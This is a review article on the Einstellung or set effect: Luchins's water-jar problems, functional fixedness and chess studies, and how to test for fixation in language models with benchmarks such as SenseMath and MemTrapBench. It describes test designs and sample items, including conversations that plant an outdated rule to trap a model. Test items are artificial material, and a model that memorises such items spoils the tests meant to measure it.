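# Fixation on elaborate solutions in language models, and the simpler options they miss

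## Water jars, candles and mental sets in people

The set effect occurs when people keep using a practised method even though a better one is available and within their ability. Psychologists also call it a mental set, or the Einstellung effect, from a German word for an attitude or a setting. Abraham Luchins gave the best-known demonstration in 1942, using arithmetic puzzles about jars of water, and later experimenters found the same effect in mazes, anagrams and chess positions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give elaborate answers to problems that have simple ones. It is hard to judge whether a similar habit causes those answers without knowing what the human experiments measured.

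### Luchins's jars

The idea predates the water-jar problems. In his McGill University master's thesis, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Shulman (1951) traces it to unpublished experiments that Zener and Karl Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. After solving a run of problems in one way, their subjects usually overlooked an obvious, simpler solution to a test problem. Luchins turned this procedure into a fixed series of problems that anyone could repeat with pencil and paper.

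Each problem names three jars, A, B and C, with no markings on their sides, and the solver has to measure out a stated amount of water. Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016), in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set*, reproduce the series, which follows one practice problem with two jars:

| Problem | A | B | C | Goal | B − A − 2C | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (set) | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | works | none |
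| 2 (set) | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | works | none |
| 3 (set) | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | works | none |
| 4 (set) | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | works | none |
| 5 (set) | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | works | none |
| 6 (critical) | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | works | A − C |
| 7 (critical) | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | works | A + C |
| 8 (extinction) | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | fails | A − C |
| 9 (critical) | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | works | A + C |
| 10 (critical) | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | works | A − C |

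In problem 1, the solver fills the 127-unit jar and pours from it into the 21-unit jar, which leaves 106 units. Filling the 3-unit jar twice from what remains, and emptying it in between, leaves 100. The formula is B − A − 2C. This is the only practical method, although pouring off 3 units nine times also leaves 100. The same formula solves all of the first five problems, called the set problems, which build the habit of using it.

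Problem 6 looks like the earlier problems but has a shorter solution. The jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units, and the goal is 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but the solver could also fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. A problem that both methods solve is called a critical problem, and using the long method on it counts as a sign of the mental set.

In problem 8, the extinction problem, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the goal is 25. The practised formula gives 76 − 28 − 6, or 42, which is wrong, while 28 − 3 is right. Two more critical problems follow, to test whether people rely less on the formula after it has failed.

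People who try the critical problems without first doing the set problems mostly use the short method, while those who have done the set problems mostly do not. Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen whom Luchins tested, 77 percent of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, some people gave up on the extinction problem and called it impossible.

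Accounts differ on how much the extinction problem weakens people's habit of using the long method. Sovansky and Ohlsson summarise Luchins as finding that people who had to use the short method once then applied it to the next two problems. Among the freshmen, however, the long method still accounted for more than 60 percent of solutions to the last two critical problems after the extinction problem, even though they had seen that it could fail.

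Luchins also had some pupils write "Don't be blind" on their papers as a warning after the sixth problem, counting the practice problem. In the account he published with Edith Luchins in 1959, over half of the people who received the warning used the simplest solution on the remaining problems. This was an improvement, but a large minority carried on as before. Some children took the phrase as just more words to remember. In the opening of a 1950 paper, which Psychology Software Tools reprints with its computer version of the task, the Luchinses judged the measures they had tried so far mostly ineffective. For that paper they used real jars and water instead of numbers on a page, and Shulman describes the results as not very successful either. The Luchinses blamed attitudes to arithmetic that people already had.

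### How much practice, and how much time

Luchins believed that one set problem was enough and that more made no difference, but he never published systematic evidence for this. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested the claim in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They gave 81 undergraduates 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems, then two critical problems, an extinction problem and two more critical problems. They asked everyone to work as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. They also excluded 16 volunteers who had already heard of Luchins's jars.

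| Set problems first | Short method on both early critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong and that flexibility falls steadily with practice. In their statistical model, each further set problem lowers the odds of using the short method on both early critical problems by a factor of 1.16. The table supports Luchins a little more than their conclusion suggests. On the critical problems, most of the decline comes with the very first set problem, and by ten the short method has nearly vanished, so more practice can reduce its use only slightly. Long practice has a clearer effect on the extinction problem, where more than half of these students failed to find 28 − 3 after 40 repetitions. The groups averaged fewer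 than fourteen people, so one or two individuals can move a percentage by ten points. The differences between neighbouring rows therefore deserve little weight, but the drop at the bottom of the last column is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Nearly all the answers to the critical problems were correct, by one method or the other, so marking only right and wrong would have shown no set effect there. The students also became faster with practice. Those given one set problem took about 32 seconds to solve it, and those given 40 took about 18 seconds on the last. Some theories of skill predict that such fluency eventually frees attention, so that with enough practice people notice the alternative and become flexible again. Crooks and McNeil found no such recovery within the range of practice they tested. The extinction problem did help, since 24 of the 81 students used the short method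 on both critical problems before it and 44 did after it.

Luchins found that people under time pressure stuck to the complex method even when a quicker one was available. Shulman describes a 1950 experiment by Milton Rokeach that varied the delay between showing people a problem and letting them write down the answer. The groups with the least time to reflect gave the most rigid solutions. Robert Harris studied emotional stress the same year by criticising or threatening some of his subjects. They were slower than the other subjects to solve the extinction problem, but used the long method on the critical problem no more often. Forming a habit and breaking it may therefore depend on different things, and an experiment with only one kind of test problem would not separate them.

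### The candle and the box

Duncker, of the Berlin experiments, is better known for a problem without arithmetic. He asked people to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box full of tacks. *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making* reviews this work and gives the solution, which is to empty the box, tack it to the wall, and stand the candle on it with melted wax. People found this extremely difficult. Duncker's explanation was that they fixated on each object's usual function, so they saw the box as a container for tacks and not as a possible shelf.

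A small change to the materials supports the explanation. People find the solution far more often if the experimenter puts the tacks on the table with the empty box beside them. They have the same objects and the same knowledge of boxes, and the only difference is that they haven't just seen the box used as a container. Psychologists call this difficulty functional fixedness, the failure to see that an object can serve a purpose other than its usual one.

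Functional fixedness and the set effect are closely related, and writers often confuse them. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* distinguishes functional fixedness, which concerns the uses of objects, from a mental set, which concerns a familiar solution that earlier problems trigger. The two also differ in practice, because people usually get stuck on the candle problem and know it, whereas on a critical jar problem they get the right answer and have no reason to suspect that they missed a simpler method.

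### What chess players look at

Experts form their habits over years of play or work, rather than in a few minutes as people do with the water jars. Chess is convenient for studying these habits because a position can contain both a famous solution and a better but obscure one. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) describe positions where the famous solution was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to lure an opposing piece onto a square where it blocks its own king's escape. Most of the players failed to find a much less familiar sequence that gave checkmate in three moves from the same position.

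The players may have stopped looking because they already had a forced win. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested this possibility in 2008 by recording players' eye movements. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one. The first idea kept directing their attention while they believed they had put it aside, so a solver's own report of having searched for alternatives is rather weak evidence that the search took place.

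Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a similar pattern in experts and novices when the familiar move was good but not the best. Players who chose that move kept looking at it throughout, while the experts who found the best move gradually shifted their attention away from it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. People seem to drop a habit much more easily when it leads to disaster than when it leads to a passable result.

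Work on the jars supports the same conclusion. In a Japanese experiment, *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, 60 students solved problems with five jars, such as making 14 from jars of 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41. The trained method was 79 − 24 − 41 and the short one was 79 − 65. The researchers compared the attention of students who found the short method with that of students who did not. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a summary of such research, reports that people who never shift to another solution keep their attention on the elements of the standard one. People who think aloud while they look for another method also keep starting from the wrong jar.

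The chess habit and the jar habit have different origins. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes a long-term set from a short-term one. A long-term set rests on expertise and appears when a situation resembles earlier experience, while a short-term set forms when someone repeats one solution over a short period. Someone could be prone to one kind of set but much less prone to the other.

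### Two explanations

Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, ask why people get stuck on problems they eventually solve, and so were able to solve all along. They propose that past experience shapes how people first represent a problem, and therefore which solutions they consider. On this account, if none of those solutions works, people reach an impasse and get past it by changing the representation.

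Knoblich and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens, and tested them with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver has to make true by moving one stick. IV = III + III is easy. Moving the first stick of IV to the other side of the V gives VI = III + III, and the solver has to give up only the assumption that the numbers in an equation are fixed. III = III + III is harder, because the solver has to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat to get III = III = III. That requires accepting a change to an operator, and a statement that merely repeats itself, which students never need to do in school arithmetic. Knoblich and colleagues call giving up such assumptions constraint relaxation, and they predict that an assumption is harder to give up when it affects more of the equation's structure.

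The other process is chunk decomposition, which means breaking a familiar pattern into its parts. VII is easy to split into V, I and I because each part means something by itself. X is harder to split because half an X is only a slanted stick. This makes XI = III + III difficult, even though sliding one stick to turn the X into a V solves it. Results from four experiments agreed with the predictions. The theory also predicts that a change of representation lasts, so someone who has taken one X apart should have no trouble with the next.

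This account fits the candle problem very well, and it offers a possible explanation of the extinction problem, where the old method fails and people have to find another. It explains the critical problems less well, because Knoblich and colleagues treat representational change as a response to persistent failure, and the old method still works on those problems. The prediction of lasting change also fits the jar results imperfectly, since 37 of Crooks and McNeil's 81 students did not use the short method on both of the critical problems that followed the extinction problem, although most of them had just solved it.

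On the rival account, the long method may not be such a bad choice. Shulman suggested in 1951 that a practised solver gets through a critical problem in a few seconds, and would probably take longer to stop and find the short solution than to repeat the long one. Binz and Schulz (2022) formalised this idea in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*. They reconstructed the data from the conditions in Luchins's thesis, including the warnings and the time pressure, and fitted a model in which people start with preferences among solutions and adjust them towards better results as far as time allows. In the model, people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid demanding computation, and learn which solutions the environment tends to reward. Removing any one of these components left some of Luchins's findings unexplained.

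The usual mathematics of such models is simple enough to show. The probability of choosing a method *m* is proportional to

p(m) × exp(β × U(m)),

where p(m) is the strength of the habit, U(m) is how good the method is, and β grows with the time and effort that the solver can spend on the decision. Suppose that practice has given the long method a habit strength of 0.9 and the short one 0.1, and that the short method is better by one unit. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) With β at 1, the solver picks the short method about 23 percent of the time. With β at 3, the figure rises to about 69 percent. More practice lowers it again, by raising the 0.9. The formula thus gives both the effect of practice and the effect of hurry, and at no point is the solver blind to anything.

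A computer model by Sovansky and Ohlsson first attempts to replay the last successful solution from memory, and works towards the goal step by step only if that fails. A version that could hold five steps in memory replayed the long method on 90 percent of runs of the first two critical problems. A version that could hold only three steps could not store the four-step formula, so it had to work out each problem afresh, and it always found the short solution. Among 67 students, those with larger working memories used the short method somewhat less (a correlation of −0.28), although a direct comparison of the high and low groups showed no significant difference. This is thin evidence that a more capable solver is not necessarily more flexible.

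The effort-saving explanation is convincing for the critical problems, where keeping the old method takes only a few extra seconds. It is less convincing for the extinction problem, where a student who declares 28 − 3 impossible saves some effort but misses the answer. That makes sense only if the habit is very strong or the deadline very short. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* usefully distinguishes forced switches, where the known strategy has stopped working, from optional ones, where it still works and a better one may or may not exist. Searching for another strategy clearly makes sense when the switch is forced, but when it is optional, the search can easily take more effort than it saves.

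The two explanations can both be true. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* proposes that people avoid both the effort of representing a task in detail and the effort of switching from one representation to another. On that view, it can be sensible to avoid switching. Another possibility is harder to rule out. After five problems with the same solution, participants may think the experimenter wants that solution and give it for that reason.

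### What a language model is

A language model is a large network of numerical settings, called weights, that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Most tokens are words or parts of words. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In training, developers first adjust the weights over an enormous body of text until the predictions become good, then adjust them further so that the model more often produces answers that human raters prefer or that an automatic check confirms. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a method that appeared in thousands of textbook solutions can leave a lasting preference in them, much as years of play can leave a chess player with a preference for the smothered mate. A set effect with this origin is called a training-induced set.

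Everything else that shapes an answer has to be in the text the model receives at that moment. The context window is the maximum amount of such text, and it may hold the developer's instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, and the results of tool calls, which are requests the model makes to other software such as a search engine or a calculator. People often put a few worked examples before a question, because models tend to continue the pattern and often answer better as a result. The examples change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Five solved jar problems followed by a sixth would be an ordinary prompt of this kind, and would also repeat Luchins's experiment. A context-induced set is a set effect that comes from earlier problems, answers or tool calls in the current input. A participant may repeat the earlier method out of politeness,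 and this explanation applies more strongly to models, since worked examples in a prompt usually *are* a request to use the same method.

Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. The chain gives the model room to try a method, check it and start again, so in principle the model could find a shorter method there. The chain also takes computing time, and *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) examines its length in the same resource-rational terms that Binz and Schulz apply to people. The analogy needs some care, because a student who looks for a shortcut saves effort, whereas a model has a reason to be brief only if its training or instructions supply one. If a model writes in the chain that it is looking for a simpler method, that statement deserves the same caution as the chess players' reports.

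With people, an experimenter can keep the two kinds of set fairly well apart by excluding anyone who already knows the puzzle, as Crooks and McNeil did with 16 of their volunteers. But Luchins's jar problems have been in print since 1942, so they are very probably in the training data of a model trained on a large share of the world's public text.

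## Giving the water-jar experiment to a language model

Luchins's problems are easy to put into a prompt, but the answers are harder to interpret. A model that gives 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 on the sixth problem may be reusing the method that worked on the first five. Alternatively, it may tend to use long methods in general, be unable to find 23 − 3, or be repeating a page about Luchins from its training data.

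### What a fair test needs

The most important addition is a control run, in which the same model gets the same critical problems with no set problems before them. People mostly find the short method under these conditions, but a model may not. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models arithmetic problems with built-in shortcuts, such as 98 × 34, which equals 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34, without any practice problems first. On the four-digit versions, the models used a shortcut in only 20 to 39 percent of their answers. If an experimenter had put five long multiplications before these problems and found the long method in 70 percent of the answers, that would look like a strong set effect, but the models might well have done the same without the practice.

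Part of this preference may come from the standard prompt in *SenseMath*, which instructed the models to show step-by-step reasoning and so came close to asking for the long method. The five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so an experimenter should measure the rate again for each new model.

A control run with nothing before the critical problem also gives the model much less text to read, and the amount of text could affect the answer on its own. A second control can address this by starting with five problems that each need a different method. Unlike a student, a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the developer has added a memory feature, so researchers can test the same model with and without the set problems, on the same items, hundreds of times.

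The experimenter also has to show that the model can find the short method, because otherwise its failure to use it isn't evidence of a habit. Zhuang and colleagues tried a second prompt that asked for "only easy calculations" and number sense, without naming any shortcut. Shortcut use rose to between 68 and 86 percent, but attempting a shortcut doesn't show that a model can use it correctly. With the new prompt, Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed on problems with a good shortcut, and it fell by 8 to 10 points on matched problems with a weak shortcut or none. Asking a model whether a shortcut exists is an even poorer test of ability, since GPT-4o-mini said yes to every problem, including those without one. Extinction problems in a fresh conversation are a better test, because a model that gets a series of them right can evidently find the short method.

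Luchins's own numbers are a poor choice for testing a language model, because the model could have memorised the answers. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, reuses three of his set problems and three of his critical problems, and prints the shortest solution beside each. Other psychological tests have already lost much of their value for this reason. Zhong, Song and Li (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities*, reviewed 101 studies that gave such tests to models. They report that models score near the maximum on the Remote Associates Test, which asks for one word that links three others. They say these scores are no longer reliable evidence of ability, because published test items have probably leaked into the training data.

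New jar problems are easy to make. A critical problem needs both methods to give the same amount, so B − A − 2C = A − C, which means that B = 2A + C. Any A and C will then do, as long as A is larger than C. (If the short method is A + C, the rule becomes B = 2A + 3C.) A different B turns the critical problem into an extinction problem. These examples use invented numbers:

| Kind of problem | A | B | C | Goal | B − A − 2C | A − C |
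|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 37 | 96 | 5 | 49 | 49, works | 32, fails |
| Critical | 37 | 79 | 5 | 32 | 32, works | 32, works |
| Extinction | 37 | 96 | 5 | 32 | 49, fails | 32, works |

A program should check each new set problem for accidental shortcuts. Luchins's problem 4, a set problem, has one. Its jars hold 9, 42 and 6 units, and 9 + 6 + 6 makes the required 21 with three jarfuls instead of four.

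Even with new numbers, a model may recognise three jars and a run of similar problems as Luchins's test, and so produce the short method because accounts of the test include one. The control run cannot correct for this, because only the run with the set problems looks like the famous experiment. A new story may help. *Artificial Neuropsychology* (2023) turned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, into a task about using a crane to collect clean mountain water. But the goal in the new version was to collect as much drinking water as possible in as few moves as possible, so the task changed along with the story. Zhong and colleagues describe a more careful precedent from research on judgement, in which Suri and colleagues wrote new problems with the same structure as the classic ones, then checked with 220 people that the new versions still produced the expected biases.

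Finally, the experimenter should decide what "longer" means before seeing any answers. With jars, the obvious measure is the number of jarfuls, which is four for the long method and two for the short one. The answer names the jars, so a program can identify the method from it, however many words the model wrote before answering. Explaining the short method at enormous length is a different fault from choosing the long method.

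*SenseMath* shows the problems a looser measure can cause. It used GPT-4.1-mini, one of the five models under test, to sort the answers according to a written rubric. The rubric treats estimation and skipped steps as signs of a shortcut, and the "easy calculations" prompt asked for estimation and brief reasoning. Some of the jump to 68–86 percent may therefore come from models following the wording of the prompt. One of the published examples is 23 + 22 = ? + 18, where the supposed shortcut is to work out 23 + 22 − 18. Most people would call that the ordinary method, and counting operations would have exposed the mistake.

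The model also needs a reason to prefer the shorter method. In *Mind the Trap*, the experimenters told people to use the simplest and shortest solution. If both runs include that instruction, a model that repeats the long method is less likely to have interpreted the earlier answers as a request to copy them.

### Calculating the effect

The set effect is then a simple difference:

set effect = P(long method after set problems) − P(long method without set problems)

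Both probabilities come from critical problems only. Suppose a model answers 200 critical problems in each run, with these results (the counts are invented):

| Run | Long method | Short method | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After set problems | 150 | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| Without set problems | 120 | 70 | 10 | 200 |

The model used the long method on 75 percent of problems after practice and 60 percent without it, so practice increased its use by 15 percentage points. Someone who saw only the run with practice would have attributed the full 75 percent to habit. Both percentages include wrong answers in the total, because excluding them could make a change in accuracy look like a change of method.

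Sampling error matters too. The standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of problems in each run. Here it comes to about 4.6 points, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 6 to 24 points. With only 20 problems in each run, the same rates would give a range from about −14 to 44, and the experimenter could not even be sure that the effect was above zero.

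The control rate also limits how large the effect can be. If a model already uses the long method 60 percent of the time, that rate can rise by at most 40 points, and a model that always uses it cannot show a set effect. If every answer without a shortcut in *SenseMath* used the long method, the models' use of it could have risen by only 20 to 39 points on the four-digit problems. Problems on which the model usually finds the short method unaided are therefore a better choice. Longer numbers may help, because shortcut use under the standard prompt rose to between 37 and 59 percent with sixteen digits. They also make the choice of method matter more for accuracy. On eight-digit problems, the prompt for easy calculations raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 15 points, presumably because long calculations give more chances for error.

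A run of similar problems might also reduce fixation by making a model more likely to check for an exception, especially if its training data contain many puzzles that end with a twist.

### Jar puzzles that build no habit

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web up to December 2026 found no direct water-jar test of the set effect on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Zhong and colleagues, whose main search ran until March 2026, don't describe one either. Their review is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because they excluded studies that relied on external tools, elaborate prompting or several models working together. Still, the experiment is famous and inexpensive to run, so a test should have turned up somewhere if one had been published.

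Several papers give models a different kind of water puzzle, in which the solver fills, empties and pours between two jugs until one holds the right amount. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, include it among nine puzzles that they make steadily harder, to find the point at which accuracy collapses. They test recent models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *NL2GenSym* (2025) lists the minimum number of decision steps for each of 25 easy and 25 medium jug puzzles, which could be used to check whether a model's solution is longer than it needs to be. But neither set of jug puzzles begins with a run of problems that share one method, so neither can be used to test whether a model carries a habit over to later puzzles.

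### Sums with a shortcut

The nearest thing to Luchins's experiment is a study that Haq and colleagues published in January 2025. They used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. The long way takes three operations, adding up the left side to get 21 and then subtracting 7. The short way is to cancel the sevens and add 5 and 9. Other problems had no shortcut and needed several steps.

Haq and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on six problems in each condition. They presented either the long problems or the shortcut problems first, and ran both orders with and without a request for written reasoning. The design is sensible because a model that sees the shortcut problems first has had no practice on the long ones, so that order can serve as the control run.

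If practice on long problems created a habit, the models should have taken more steps when those problems came first. Instead, they took one step without written reasoning and three with it, regardless of the order. Putting the long problems first mostly raised accuracy, which is unsurprising, since earlier problems often help a model with later ones.

Haq and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models had mental sets, and Zhong and colleagues repeat the conclusion in their review. Both point out that writing out their reasoning led the models to use several steps where a shortcut was available. But this happened in both orders, including the one in which the models had not yet practised anything, so the extra steps came with the request to write out the reasoning. A student asked to show all the working for 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ? will probably also write more than one line, whatever problems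 came before it.

These results don't show that the models are immune to the set effect. With written reasoning, they already took three steps before any practice, as many as the long method needs, so practice had little room to add more. Without written reasoning, an answer of 14 is the same whichever method produced it, so counting it as one step doesn't show how the model got there. Six problems are also far too few, because at the rates in the invented example above, six in each run would leave a margin of about 52 points either way.

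The models may also have acquired a set in training, where they saw many school solutions laid out in three steps, and so may write three steps whichever order is used. The experiment could not detect this because it used the same weights for both orders. Such a habit is also hard to distinguish from a general tendency to write too much. None of the three models is a reasoning model, and all are now several generations old. Zhong and colleagues reran several older studies on GPT-5.4, but the problem-solving tests they describe involved learning from feedback, weighing probabilities and adjusting to new rules, not sums like these.

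### Three failures with one name

Papers on language models use "Einstellung effect" for at least three different failures. Psychologists' definitions leave some room for this. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* describes the problem with a mental set as a "familiar but inappropriate solution", which could mean one that wastes effort or one that is wrong.

One failure is to use a longer method where a shorter one works. Critical problems measure this failure, and Haq and colleagues tried to measure it with their sums. As with Crooks and McNeil's students, accuracy scores alone would not reveal it. Studies of agents that take needless detours to their goal, and of models that write more text or code than a task requires, examine the same kind of waste. They can show that a shorter route existed, but to attribute the detour to habit, they would also need to show that the agent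 takes the shorter route when it hasn't been taught the longer one.

Another failure is to use a habitual method where it no longer works, as people do when they give up on the extinction problem. The same subtraction can measure this if failures are counted instead of long solutions. Tests that build a habit within a conversation mostly look for this failure. *MemTrapBench* (2026), for example, plants a strategy in the conversation and then changes the conditions for using it. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is also of this type. People work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without warning. Continuing to use the old rule despite the new feedback is called perseveration. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), which cites both Luchins and the manual for the card test, applies this research to agents. An agent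 that keeps calling a tool after it has stopped working shows the same failure, while one that keeps using a slow tool when a faster one is available is closer to Luchins's critical problems.

The remaining failure is mistaking a case for a familiar one and giving the familiar answer. *MedEinst* (2026) uses the term "Einstellung" in this sense, for models that keep to a common diagnosis despite a detail that rules it out. Tests that alter a well-known puzzle so that its answer becomes simple also measure this failure. So does *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which examines whether models apply learned rules of thumb where they don't belong. It cites a study in which children aged three to seven gradually learned which questions were real riddles and which they could take literally. The habit in these tests comes from training, so an experimenter can't remove it for a control run. The best substitute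 for that run is a problem that has the same structure but doesn't resemble a famous one.

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) applies the term even more broadly. Its puzzles come from a British quiz show in which contestants sort clues into groups, and some clues seem to belong together but don't. Solvers don't practise a method beforehand, so the puzzles measure how much misleading associations affect the answers, which is closest to misreading. Tests that involve unusual uses for objects measure a separate effect called functional fixedness.

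These distinctions matter for judging whether models are improving. Zhong and colleagues describe mARC, a set of clinical problems that tempt the solver towards a common diagnosis. Claude 4.1 Opus scored about 75 percent, against an average of about 66 percent for five physicians. That is good evidence about misreading in medicine, but a model could do equally well there and still use four jarfuls where two would do. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) write in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that models often stick to previously learned patterns when the context shifts. That description applies equally to an outdated method and a misread case, which may need different remedies.

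Ordinary mistakes also make the results harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues discuss a study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who gave several models twelve classic judgement problems and found that most of the errors did not resemble human biases. The models miscalculated, contradicted their own explanations, or changed their answers when asked the same question again. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a set unless it is the one the habit would produce. On Luchins's extinction problem, where the goal is 25, a model that answers 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 has probably carried over the old formula, whereas one that answers 28 − 3 = 24 has found the short method but subtracted wrongly.

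## Methods that worked earlier in the conversation

There is no published water-jar test of a recent model, so the best evidence on context-induced sets comes from experiments that establish some other habit in a conversation. These experiments show fairly clearly that earlier answers can lead a model away from a better method, but they provide much less evidence about wasted effort.

### From earlier answers to the next one

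Suppose a prompt contains Luchins's five set problems with their solutions, followed by problem 6, in which the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the goal is 20. The short solution, 23 − 3, starts with the first jar, and the long one, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, starts with the second. All five earlier solutions started with the second jar, so they raise the probability that the model starts with 49. If it outputs 49, that number becomes part of the input, and "− 23" becomes the likely continuation because the first jar came next in every example. The model can reach a correct answer this way without comparing the two methods.

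A reasoning model can compare methods before answering, but its reasoning comes from the same process and depends on the same five examples. An agent could likewise pick up a habit from its own earlier tool calls.

Researchers have two main explanations for why the examples have this effect, and both may be true. One is that the network copies patterns. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, cite work on induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Exact copying would not solve a jar problem, because the numbers change each time, so the network would have to match the role of each number, such as "the second jar".

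On the other account, the model behaves as if it were inferring which task produced the examples:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | task, question) × P(task | earlier problems),

where the sum runs over all the tasks that the conversation might represent. Suppose there are only two possibilities (the numbers are invented). There is a 10 percent chance that the user has a worksheet for practising B − A − 2C, and a 90 percent chance that the user has a mixed set of puzzles, a quarter of which need that formula. One problem that needs the formula raises the probability of the worksheet to 31 percent, two raise it to 64 percent, and five raise it to 99 percent. Most of the change comes early, much as it did with Crooks and McNeil's students.

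In 2022 Min and colleagues found some support for the second account. They replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, and accuracy hardly fell. The examples seemed to work mainly by showing the model what kind of task it had. Kossen and colleagues later found, however, that models did learn from the labels in experiments designed to isolate that ability.

Both accounts predict the long method on problem 6. They differ more on the extinction problem. A model that only copies would reuse the formula and write 76 − 28 − 3 − 3, while a model that had inferred the task could check the formula, get 42 instead of 25, and drop it.

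### A habit buried under other business

*MemTrapBench*, published in August 2026, contains 1,050 test conversations. Each began as a handwritten seed that specified a subject, a habit to establish and the right answer to a final question. GPT-5.4 expanded the seeds into conversations of 18 to 40 exchanges. Typically, the early exchanges establish a strategy or rule, unrelated exchanges follow, and the final question resembles the early ones but calls for something different. The final question never includes a hint such as "ignore previous rules". Reviewers checked that each final question had a clear answer on its own, so that asking it without the conversation could serve as the control.

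In one conversation, the user starts by setting strict rules for cleaning the flight logs of industrial drones. Every output must be in nested XML, a structured text format, with a security header and a checksum, never in plain text. The next 35 exchanges concern bug titles, release notes and reminders to colleagues. The user then mentions the drone logs again, says this is a quick local test, and asks for the voltage in one line "as a simple number". The right answer is 11.84, but models that fail typically return a full XML document.

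This is a task-boundary item, because the task changes but the old rule remains in the conversation. In the cognitive-bias items, the kind of problem stays the same but the best method changes. Other items include false safety information or a user who berates the model for giving a correct answer. Another model, GPT-5.2, rates most answers from 0 to 5 on correctness, compliance with instructions, relevance and efficiency. The scores below are averages of these ratings, so a score of 44 doesn't mean that 44 percent of the answers were right.

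| Items | Model | No history | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bias | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.95 | 44.36 |
| Cognitive bias | Qwen3-30B | 63.23 | 50.87 |
| Task boundary | Gemini 3 Flash | 87.08 | 47.01 |
| Task boundary | Qwen3-30B | 85.76 | 77.00 |

On a subset of the task-boundary items, the content of the conversation lowered the scores, rather than its length. The researchers tested this by removing the trap and keeping the rest of the relevant history. The average score was 92.29 with no history, 94.39 with the harmless history and 31.05 with the trap. A quarter of the trap history was enough to lower the score to 36.03.

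It is less certain how many of the answers were wrong. The average score from the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also fell sharply, from 95.57 to 40.07. But it rated the correctness of the answers given after the trap at about 70, while GPT-5.2 rated it at about 45. An XML document that contains 11.84 has the right number in the wrong form, and two judges could reasonably disagree about whether it is correct.

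The cognitive-bias items are more relevant to the set effect, but the evidence from them is weaker. *MemTrapBench* reports no harmless-history control for them, so conversation length may account for some of the fall in scores. The published scores also pool two kinds of problem. The instructions for writing the first kind cite the Einstellung effect and call for 30 to 40 exchanges that all need a laborious method, followed by a similar-looking problem that the same method could solve but that also has a one-line solution. That last problem is a critical problem in Luchins's sense. The second kind is an arithmetic game with a separate marking scheme that leaves out efficiency. Because the scores are pooled, it's unclear from them how much of the fall came from wasted effort.

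Even separate scores would need careful interpretation, because the same instructions require every earlier answer to include a "Technical Specification Check", which makes those answers long and formal. A model that gives a bloated answer to the one-line problem may be copying the layout of the earlier answers rather than their method. An experimenter could distinguish these effects by keeping the checks in the control conversation and varying the methods.

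The researchers also tried four memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of a conversation instead of passing on all of it. On the cognitive-bias items, Gemini scored between 46.66 and 65.48 with these systems, higher than with the full conversation but lower than with no earlier conversation. Qwen scored lower with three of the four than with the full conversation. AdaptiveMem, a prompt that warns the model about such traps, recovered some of the lost points.

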